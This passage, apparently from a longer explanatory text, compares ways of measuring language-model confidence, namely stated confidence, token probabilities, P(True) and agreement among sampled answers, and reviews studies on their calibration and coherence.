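Matta and colleagues tested whether stated confidences could all come from one set of coherent beliefs. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model. After each answer, they asked the model in a follow-up message for "the probability that your guess is correct". For each question, they grouped answers with the same meaning, averaged the stated confidences within each group, and added up the averages. The total should not exceed 1, because only one of the distinct answers can be right.

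The total of the stated confidences differed from 1 by 5.06 on average. A total can fall short of 1 by at most 1, so most of this gap must come from totals far above 1. Because nearly all the stated confidences were close to 100%, the model must have given about six different answers to a typical question and stated near-certainty in each. Anyone who paid $0.99 each for contracts on six rival answers would spend $5.94 and get back at most $1.

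In smaller tests of other models, the average gap ranged from 0.87 for LLaMA-3.3-70B to 7.50 for Qwen3-14B. Matta and colleagues suggest that some large gaps arise when models mix fractions and percentages, although their procedure was meant to discard values outside the range 0 to 1.

A gap is not always a sign of incoherence, because the total can acceptably be below 1 when the 16 sampled answers don't include every possible answer. LLaMA-3.2-3B had a gap of exactly 1.00 on every question and a calibration error of zero, which is what would happen if it gave every answer a confidence of 0% and got every one wrong. Such a model would be coherent, because it would leave all the probability to answers it had not given. Damani and colleagues avoid this problem in their version of the test by requiring only that the total be at most 1.

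Totals slightly above 1 also need not be errors. The limit is strict only for confidences based on the same information, and each rollout contains its own reasoning. In the earlier example with a success rate of 60%, calibrated confidence averaged 0.8 over the correct answers and 0.3 over the wrong ones. If all the wrong answers agreed with each other, the total would be 1.1. Matta and colleagues reply that the laws of probability still apply when the questions are asked in separate conversations. That is right for a fixed set of beliefs, but a reasoner with limited computation can learn something from working through a problem. A total of six is still a serious error, whatever reasoning produced it, because the model is nearly certain of each of six rival answers and at most one can be right.

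Two further tests used two-step questions from MuSiQue. A question of this kind would be "In which country was the director of *Fight Club* born?" The first step is to identify David Fincher, and the second is to say where he was born.

- The conjunction test compares confidence in the whole question with confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step, given the correct first answer. With 0.9 and 0.8 for the steps, confidence in the whole should be 0.72.
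- The entailment test requires that confidence in the whole question be no higher than confidence in the second step, given the correct first answer. Getting both steps right cannot be more probable than getting the second right once someone has supplied the first.

Stated confidence did well on both tests. It differed from the product of the confidences in the two steps by only 0.06 on average and broke the entailment rule on 4.9% of questions. Matta and colleagues point out that these results are an artefact of stated confidence staying near 100%. If a model states 0.98 for everything, the product of the two steps is 0.96, so it misses by 0.02, and confidence in the whole question never exceeds confidence in the second step. A model that stated 1.0 for everything would pass both tests without any knowledge of how the questions relate. For the same reason, rewording a question changed stated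 confidence by only 0.025 on average. Confidence estimated from agreement among the samples, which used the whole range from 0 to 1, broke the entailment rule on 31% of questions.

Failing either test does not always show that a model's confidence is incoherent. Matta and colleagues define success on the whole question as success on both steps, but the model states its confidence in the final answer only. A model that cannot identify which of several American directors made *Fight Club* may still be 95% confident that the director was born in the United States. If it is then told that the director was Fincher, and is unsure where he was born, its confidence can reasonably fall. This would violate the entailment rule without being incoherent. No similar explanation excuses totals far above 1 on the test of rival answers, and stated confidence fails that test badly.

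### Success rates beside rival answers

The frequency reading can explain these totals. If the number is the model's success rate on the question, it does not depend on which answer it accompanies. A model that succeeds in 60% of its attempts could correctly write "60%" after each of three rival answers. The sum of 1.8 would be meaningless because it counts the same rate three times. The test of rival answers therefore applies to the probabilities of individual answers, not to success rates.

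This removes the contradiction, but it cannot make the numbers accurate. A model that gives six different answers in 16 attempts cannot have a success rate near 100%, because at least five of those answers are wrong. It was right in at most 11 attempts, or 69%.

The average gap of 5.06 is in fact too large for any set of accurate success rates. Suppose a model states its true success rate, s, after each of 16 rollouts. On average, 16(1 − s) of its answers are wrong. Even if no two wrong answers agree, the average number of distinct answers is at most 1 + 16(1 − s), so the average total is at most

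s × (1 + 16(1 − s)) = s(17 − 16s)

This has a maximum of 4.5, when s is about 0.53, and that is 3.5 more than it should be for answer-level probabilities. Unless the answers were grouped very badly, the model's stated confidences cannot have been its success rates.

The stated confidences could still have been very poor estimates of success rates. Matta and colleagues measured calibration with a variant of the ECE that takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For stated confidence, the result was 0.778. Since nearly all the numbers were close to 100%, this implies that only about one answer in five was correct. The AUROC was 0.559, so the numbers barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Reading them as frequencies therefore replaces an incoherent set of beliefs with a success rate overstated by almost 80 percentage points. Avoiding the contradiction is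 little reason to prefer this reading, because the model was asked about its guess and not about its success rate.

Training can bring the totals down. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. On new HotpotQA questions, the totals clustered tightly around 1. A model that stated its success rate as its confidence in every answer would usually produce higher totals when it gave several answers and was often right. The result favours the answer-level reading for this model on this set, although a total near 1 also arises when a model gives the same answer every time and is sure of it. On other question sets the totals rose above 1, but they stayed much closer to it than those of a model trained only to answer correctly.

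## Comparison with token probabilities

A stated confidence of 80% can be read as an estimate of how often a model answers correctly. The model's token probabilities are related to this success rate because they determine how often the model writes each possible answer. But a token probability applies to one piece of text in one context, while the success rate covers every wording of a correct answer and every line of reasoning that could lead to it.

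### The probability of a string

To find the probability of an answer, software gives the model the prompt followed by the answer, and records the probability of each answer token given all the text before it. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, write the probability of the whole answer as the product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. At a temperature of 1, this is the probability that sampling produces exactly this string.

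The table gives made-up probabilities for three replies a model might give when asked for the capital of France. For simplicity, each word counts as one token, and the token that ends the reply is left out.

| Reply | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It's Paris | 0.30, 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The capital is Paris | 0.16, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

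The model answers "Paris" in one wording or another 93% of the time, but no single string has a probability above 0.50. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute such sums for groups of sampled answers in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. Since Paris is the right answer, 0.93 is also the model's success rate, apart from any rarer wordings. If the model had put the same probabilities on "Lyon", the sum would still be 0.93, but the success rate would be close to zero. Token probabilities show how likely the model is to give an answer, and calculating a success rate from them also requires a reference answer.

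The product also shrinks as an answer gets longer, because each further token multiplies it by a number below 1. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by this mean. In the example, normalisation moves the longest reply from last place to first, because predictable tokens such as "is" raise its average. The normalised scores measure how predictable each reply's tokens were on average. They can't be the probabilities of the three replies, because they add up to 1.65 and the probabilities of different replies can't total more than 1.

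Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems because each option has a one-letter label. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that the letter probabilities of their largest model, with 52 billion weights, were well calibrated on a wide range of such questions. They did not expect this to hold if the model could not see the options first, since "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would then compete for probability. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), which compares 23 newer models, also reports that letter probabilities were the best calibrated of the signals tested on multiple-choice questions. Without the options, averaging the token probabilities of free-form answers from five models gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of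 0.537. Confidence expressed in phrases such as "possibly" was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.490.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the wording problem by asking the model whether its own answer was true. They sampled an answer, then showed the model the question with this "proposed answer" and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model assigned to "(A)" as its reply.

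P(True) and confidence stated after an answer both concern whether that particular answer is correct, so each should be the same for "Paris" and "It's Paris". In practice, wording can make a difference. Kim and Kang gave models correct answers to TriviaQA questions and asked them to state their confidence in each. Stated confidence was 0.114 higher on average for the reference answer than for another accepted form of it.

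Software reads P(True) from the model's probability distribution over the next token, whereas stated confidence is a number the model writes. P(True) therefore doesn't depend on random sampling and can take any value between 0 and 1. Reading it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. P(True) is also only the probability that the model chooses the label "(A)", for "True", which can differ from its confidence in the answer. A model that is 70% sure an answer is correct, and always picks the label it considers more likely to be right, would have a P(True) of 1.

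Training that rewards correct choices could push a model in this direction. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated on ordinary evaluations. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely corrected this on three evaluations.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

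### The number and the probability of the number

A model generates its stated confidence as text, so it has some probability of writing "80%" rather than "60%". Li and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear whether to trust the stated number or the probability of writing it. Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore treat the stated number as a draw from a distribution over possible numbers in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

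Suppose that after answering "contralto", a model would write "80%" with probability 0.6, "95%" with probability 0.3 and "60%" with probability 0.1. Its expected confidence is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

E[c] = Σ c · π(c | x, z, y)

Here π(c | x, z, y) is the probability that the model writes the number c after question x, reasoning z and answer y. In the example, the result is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.825. When a number takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. When a number can be written in different ways, such as "80%" and "0.8", its probability is the sum of their probabilities. If the model might also write something other than a number, the result is the weighted sum divided by the total probability of all the numbers.

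The frequency reading uses either the value the model writes, 0.80, or the expected value, 0.825. It does not use the 0.6 probability, which means that about six in ten repeated requests would produce "80%" and does not directly measure how often "contralto" is correct. If the model wrote "80%" every time, its estimate would still be 80%.

The expected value is the better estimate of the two because drawing the number at random adds the number's variance, about 0.010 in this example, to the expected Brier score.

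Averaging cannot correct a distribution of stated confidence that is centered too high. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics question from each of three reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the numbers clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong. The expected confidence of such a model is therefore also high.

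Li and colleagues ask the model for a letter instead of a number. It replies "A" if it has enough information to answer now, or "S" if it needs to seek more. They divide the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "S", and train the model so that the result matches its success rate, measured by sampling answers. For Kimi K2.6 on hospital diagnoses, this training lowered the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.105. A token probability can therefore serve as an estimate of a success rate, but it may need training. Before training, Kimi's stated confidence had a better Brier score (0.131) than its token probability (0.219), but for Qwen3.8-27B on medical exam questions, the token probability had the better score (0.143, against 0.174 for stated confidence).

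### Why reasoning inflates token probabilities

When a model reasons before it answers, the answer tokens come after text that has usually settled the answer already. The probability of giving answer y to a question is an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

Software that scores a finished response measures only P(y | x, z), where z is the reasoning the model wrote in that response. Suppose the model's reasoning on the flu problem reaches the right answer, 13, in 60% of attempts and 14 in the other 40%. Suppose also that the model then gives the number it reached with probability 0.99 and the other number with probability 0.01. The score is 0.99 in nearly every attempt, right or wrong, because it measures how reliably the model repeats its own conclusion. Before any reasoning is written, the probability that the model will answer 13 is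 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60.

Damani and colleagues found this inflation in a model they had trained only to answer correctly. They scored each answer by the average probability of its tokens on HotpotQA, where the model got 63.0% of the questions right. The ECE and the Brier score were both 0.36. If every answer had scored exactly 1, both would have been 0.37, so almost all the scores must have been close to 1. The AUROC was still 0.72, which was possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A correct answer at 0.999 and a wrong one at 0.98 are in the right order, although both scores are far too high for a model that is wrong on more than a third of the questions. The same model's stated confidence was just as inflated, with an ECE of 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50, which means it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

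Welch and colleagues compared vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with and without written reasoning across 16 combinations of model and question set. Reasoning worsened the ECE of the answer's string probability in 13 of them. They also tested a measure much like P(True), the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct. Reasoning improved the ECE of that measure in 10 of the 16 combinations.

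Welch and colleagues attribute the effect to the answer appearing in the reasoning. Length alone doesn't explain it, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average. To test their explanation, they blanked out every mention of the answer in the reasoning, left the final answer unchanged, and computed its probability again. The table shows the rank correlation between that probability and correctness for one model, on questions where the reasoning had mentioned the answer.

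| Text before the answer | OK-VQA (general knowledge) | MathVista (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| Full reasoning | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 0.378 | 0.055 |
| Reasoning without as many random tokens | 0.161 | −0.083 |

On OK-VQA, blanking out the answer restored the whole correlation, while removing random tokens had little effect. This is good evidence that the model was largely copying. On MathVista, blanking out the answer restored almost none of the correlation. A calculation can determine an answer without stating it, and blanks may also damage the calculation, as the result for random tokens suggests.

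In a smaller experiment, Welch and colleagues asked one model to reason about and answer the same question several times in one conversation, with its earlier answers still visible. They did this for 200 MathVista questions. The probability of the first answer was clearly below 1, but from the second round onwards it was close to 1. They report that the model became more likely to repeat its answer but did not become more accurate.

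### The same answer in a different context

The text before an answer also matters when the model does no reasoning. Kim and Kang asked five open models questions from four sets, giving 20 combinations of model and question set, and had the models state a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then computed each answer's length-normalised token probability with different text before it, keeping the answers, stated confidences and grades fixed. One version used the bare question followed by "Answer:", and another used the original prompt under which the model had written the answer.

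The average token score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. The table shows each signal's average performance over the 20 combinations.

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE of the token score hardly changed, despite large changes in opposite directions across combinations. With the bare question, the ECEs of stated confidence and token probability differed by 0.304 on average, regardless of which was lower. Switching to the original prompt shifted this gap by 0.287 on average, up in some combinations and down in others. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch changed which signal was better calibrated.

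Which prompt gave better-calibrated token scores depended mostly on the model's accuracy. Token scores were usually below accuracy after the bare question and always above it after the original prompt, and high scores are a better match for a model that is usually right. The original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%. Token scores also ranked answers better under the original prompt, with a higher AUROC in all 20 combinations.

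The Paris example suggests one reason. After a bare question, a chat model may well begin with "The capital is", which leaves little probability for "Paris" as the first word. An instruction to give only a short guess makes such openings much less likely. Kim and Kang's tests of intermediate prompts fit this explanation. With "Answer:" placed at the start of the model's reply, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.153 higher than that of the token score. Adding an instruction to reply with only a short guess, without mentioning confidence, made it 0.019 lower. With the full confidence prompt, it was 0.055 lower.

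A claim that one signal is better calibrated than the other therefore holds only for a particular prompt and way of combining token probabilities. It also depends on the grading rule. When Kim and Kang switched to exact matching on three of the question sets, the ECE gap changed by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. A comparison that reports none of these choices is weak evidence about the signals themselves.

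The original prompt is better suited to the frequency reading, because a token probability computed after the bare question, with different instructions, describes a different policy from the one that produced the answer. Under the original prompt, the token score beat stated confidence on both measures. But its ECE of 0.308 is still poor, and these models answered without reasoning, so their token probabilities were not subject to the inflation described above.

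### How closely the two signals agree

Stated confidence seems to be a poor report of token probability, since the two rise and fall together only weakly. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers compared with the probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135, so one signal accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation between averages over whole tasks and models was 0.48, which could easily give the impression that the signals agree on individual questions. Experiments on models' internal activity also suggest that stated confidence is not a direct readout of token probabilities.

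The correlation tended to be higher on easier tasks, but eight tasks were too few to establish a trend. One exception was Ruin Names, where models choose the humorous misspelling of an artist's or film's name. Models did rather badly on it, yet their two signals agreed comparatively well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence may have followed how familiar the spelling looked, so the two signals could have agreed because they shared the same mistake.

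A low correlation between stated confidence and token probability does not show which of the two is inaccurate, because the correlation can also be low when either one barely varies. The correlation averaged 0.340 for Qwen2.5 models and 0.218 for their successors, Qwen3. In the 14-billion-parameter versions without chat training, the standard deviation of stated confidence on the ten-point scale was 1.23 points for Qwen2.5 and 0.71 for Qwen3. In chat-trained models, the option probabilities were also often close to 1, so neither measure varied much.

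The evidence on differences between languages concerns calibration rather than correlation. Terranova and colleagues asked their models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Overall, option probabilities were the best calibrated signal and stated percentages were the worst. Averaged over all methods, ECE was lowest in English, but the difference from French was not statistically significant. Lower accuracy in the other languages explained only part of the difference in ECE.

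The language gaps were easier to detect in option probabilities than in stated percentages. Across all pairs of languages and four performance measures, 46 of 84 differences were statistically significant for option probabilities, compared with 10 for stated percentages, whose results varied more. Chat training made option probabilities less well calibrated and stated confidence better calibrated, so a ranking of the two signals for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

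## Comparison with agreement among sampled answers

A token probability belongs to one string, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" get separate scores. Sampling avoids this problem because a researcher can draw several responses from the model, group the answers that mean the same, and count them. The agreement rate of an answer is the share of samples in its group, so an answer that appears in six of ten samples has an agreement rate of 0.6. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the agreement rate of the most common answer as a target for training stated confidence.

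Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" seven times and "Canberra" three times. The agreement rate of "Sydney" is 0.7, but the estimated success rate is 0.3, because Canberra is the capital. The success rate is the agreement rate of the correct answer, so estimating it requires an answer key, while counting matching answers does not. When the most common answer has an agreement rate of 0.7, the success rate is 0.7 if that answer is correct and at most 0.3 otherwise.

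Small samples also exaggerate agreement. If a model gives two answers equally often, the more common one in a batch of ten has an average share of 0.62, because chance usually puts one ahead.

### Grouping by meaning and semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then measure how spread out the groups are:

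H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of samples in group k. This quantity, the semantic entropy, is 0 if all ten samples agree, 0.61 for the seven "Sydney" and three "Canberra" answers, and 2.30 if all ten differ (with natural logarithms). It describes the question as a whole, so it is the same whichever answer the model gives. It would also be 0.61 if seven samples had said "Canberra" and three "Sydney".

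Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted mistakes with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues caution that semantic entropy does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

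The grouping can also be wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method counted these as two different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

Researchers can check automatic measures of similarity against people's judgements. In *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 2,976 people rated how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. The rank correlations between these ratings and four standard similarity measures were 0.71 to 0.75 overall, but only 0.51 to 0.70 for requests that real users had sent to chatbots. Agreement rates are therefore most trustworthy for short answers that are easy to compare.

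### What agreement has to do with belief

If a model answers "Sydney" in seven of ten samples, that shows what it tends to write. Reading this as 70% confidence that Sydney is the capital requires what Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness, the assumption that, at the temperature used, the model gives each answer with a probability equal to its credence in that answer. They note that research on agreement usually makes this assumption without saying so. For agreement to match correctness, the credences must also be calibrated.

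Sampling faithfulness is a demanding assumption because temperature changes how often a model gives each answer. Suppose "Sydney" and "Canberra" are single tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, which Matta and colleagues used in their main tests, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16. The model's beliefs about Australia presumably do not depend on this setting, so sampling faithfulness can hold at no more than one of these temperatures.

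A model can also repeat the same wrong answer across samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Other errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, but these repeated errors did not. Semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and question set, but for repeated errors the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54. It could fall below 0.5 because samples always agreed on the repeated errors, by definition, but sometimes disagreed when the original answer was correct.

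A repeated error does not necessarily violate sampling faithfulness. If a model is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, ten "Sydney" answers accurately represent its belief, even though the belief is false. Sampling would be unfaithful if a model had no information favoring any of four options but chose option A every time, because its agreement rate would be 1 while its credence in A would be perhaps 0.25.

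In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found some of this second kind of agreement by shuffling the options in GPQA questions. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29 after shuffling, as cited in Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026).

Ding's main data came from 53 graduate students, who each drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less, but its majority answers were right slightly more often (52% against 48%). The rank correlation between GPT-4.1's agreement and its share of correct samples, which estimates its success rate, was only 0.19. Because the students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, Ding repeated the comparison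 on 48 questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than GPT-4.1 mini's, but its answers were no more accurate.

Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. "Who played Spider-Man?" has at least three good answers, and a model that has learned all three might give each one a third of the time. Each answer would then have an agreement rate of 0.33, even though the model is fully confident in all of them. If the grader accepted all three, the success rate would be 1. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) tries to measure the uncertainty that comes from the question itself, and its estimates were clearly higher for ambiguous questions than for unambiguous ones. Matta and colleagues' definition of credence excludes ambiguous questions because it allows only one correct answer per question.

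Finally, training can make a model's answers more uniform without making them more accurate. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) followed a model through two stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example responses, left its answers nearly as diverse as before. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model towards responses that raters prefer, then removed most of this diversity. The average entropy of individual tokens fell much less, to 66% of its earlier value. The model was therefore still considerably uncertain about its next token, but this uncertainty no longer led to different answers. When all the samples fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero and cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one.

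Written reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned. For the 8-billion-weight model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The typical increase was nearly as large (0.124 instead of 0.133) on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. This suggests that little of the increase arises because models get fewer and harder questions wrong when they reason.

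Although reasoning made agreement less useful, it also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average.

### Why next-token training might calibrate agreement

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why agreement among sampled answers is sometimes calibrated. They call a model semantically calibrated if the agreement rate for its most common answer matches how often that answer is correct. For example, among questions where the most common answer has an agreement rate of 0.7, that answer should be correct 70% of the time.

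The explanation concerns base models, which are trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. Suppose such a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on a group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could reduce its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less probable and every other response slightly more probable. Lowering the answer's total probability from 70% to 60% would cut the average loss per question by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

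They then assume that if a model could easily learn an adjustment that lowers its loss, it would already have learned it during training. They have not fully proved this, but the assumption is fairly modest, since it does not require the model to be the best possible predictor.

The remaining question is when the adjustment is easy to learn. The model writes one token at a time, so it has to begin adjusting at the first token, before it has given an answer. Suppose its most common answer to a question is "Paris", and it needs to lower the total for all wordings of that answer from 70% to 60%. It should open with "Paris" less often and with "Rome" more often. If "It's" leads to "Paris" 70% of the time, like the model's responses in general, its probability should stay the same. The new probability of each token is proportional to

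P(token) · (1 − g + w · g)

Here g is the probability that a response continuing with this token will end in the most common answer. The factor w is the ratio of that answer's new odds to its old odds, which is 0.64 when its probability falls from 70% to 60%. In that case, the probability of "Paris", which has a g of 1, falls by a seventh, and the probability of "Rome", which has a g of 0, rises by a third. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could make these changes if the model could already compute g.

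The model must therefore be able to predict its own distribution of answers before it writes anything, but it does not need to identify the correct answer. This seems feasible when the model is asked for the capital of France. For a long calculation, a model usually cannot predict its final answer before doing the work, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step. It also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO, which do not minimise the cross-entropy loss.

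### Tests on base and chat models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1. Every prompt included five worked examples in the desired answer style, which was a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, step-by-step reasoning.

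Base models that answered in a few words or one sentence were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments. This was true even of models with fewer than a billion weights, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Chat models were often miscalibrated, usually because their agreement was too high for their accuracy. In a comparison of three versions of one Mistral model, the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original training.

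Base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but they became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but the share of sampled answers that matched it was often much lower than that accuracy. Chat models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

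Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by giving five base models a small amount of extra training to predict, from the question alone, which answers they would give. The models and answer styles for which this worked well also had the lowest calibration errors. Most of the failures involved step-by-step reasoning, as expected from the theory. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although it covers only one model family and one question set.

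People mostly ask chat models for their confidence, so the good results for base models may not carry over, and the evidence on chat models is mixed. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) evaluated 20 models on scientific questions and found that agreement remained reliable where instruction tuning had made token probabilities largely uninformative. Terranova and colleagues found that chat training made agreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated. Matta and colleagues found the reverse when they compared a Llama model with a version trained further on human feedback. The calibration error of agreement fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498. This comparison used only 200 questions, so it is weaker evidence than the larger studies.

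### Why 70% agreement does not mean a 70% success rate

Even perfect semantic calibration would not turn agreement into a success rate, because it describes only the most common answer. Take a large group of questions where the most common answer has an agreement rate of 0.7 and is right on 70% of the questions. A single rollout does not always give the most common answer, so it is right less often:

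| Most common answer | Share of questions | Success rate on each question | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| Wrong | 30% | 0% to 30% | 0.3 × (0 to 0.3) = 0% to 9% |
| All questions | 100% | | 49% to 58% |

When the most common answer is wrong, it makes up 70% of the rollouts, so at most 30% can be correct. The average success rate is therefore between 49% and 58%. For any agreement rate m of at least one half, the range is from m² to m² + (1 − m)². At 90% agreement, the range is 81% to 82%.

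Agreement can therefore be well calibrated as the probability that the most common answer is correct, yet far exceed the model's success rate on the questions where that answer is wrong.

Agreement can also match the success rate while being miscalibrated for the most common answer. If the most common answer to each question has an agreement rate of 0.6 and is always right, agreement is badly underconfident about that answer, but it equals the success rate on each question, which is also 0.6. Base models that reasoned on GSM8K came close to this case. Their agreement rates failed the calibration test but must have been close to their success rates.

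Semantic calibration does not extend to the less common answers because the argument about easy improvements does not apply to them. Calibrating every possible answer would take far more adjustments, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect a model to learn them all. If the less common answers were calibrated too, agreement would be a good estimate of the answer-level probability, such as 0.7 for one answer and 0.3 for the only other answer, but it would still not show which was correct.

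### Agreement beside stated confidence

Matta and colleagues also measured agreement in their test on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions. Agreement was far more informative than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.559 and a calibration error of 0.251 against 0.778.

Agreement did less well on the tests of coherence, breaking the entailment rule on 31% of the two-step questions. Matta and colleagues say this could be because the model's credences are incoherent, or because sampling faithfulness fails, meaning that the samples do not represent those credences. Agreement cannot fail the test on which stated confidence did worst, because the agreement rates of rival answers automatically add up to 1.

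Sampling noise may account for some of these violations. With 16 samples, the standard error of an agreement rate can be as high as 0.125, which is enough to reverse the order of two similar rates. Matta and colleagues reply that their inconsistency scores for reworded prompts rose when they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16, although more samples should have reduced the noise. Their result, though from a different test, is evidence that noise is not the whole explanation.

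Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. For each question, they calculated the share of samples that gave the majority answer and the average confidence stated in those samples. They then averaged these two signals. The table shows how well each signal separated correct majority answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

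| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, stated confidence did better than agreement with the same number of samples, although agreement did better on a few tasks, including law. This result may differ from Matta and colleagues' because the questions were different. Stated confidence was nearly constant on SimpleQA, so it could add little, but the Tartu models' stated confidence evidently varied enough to be useful.

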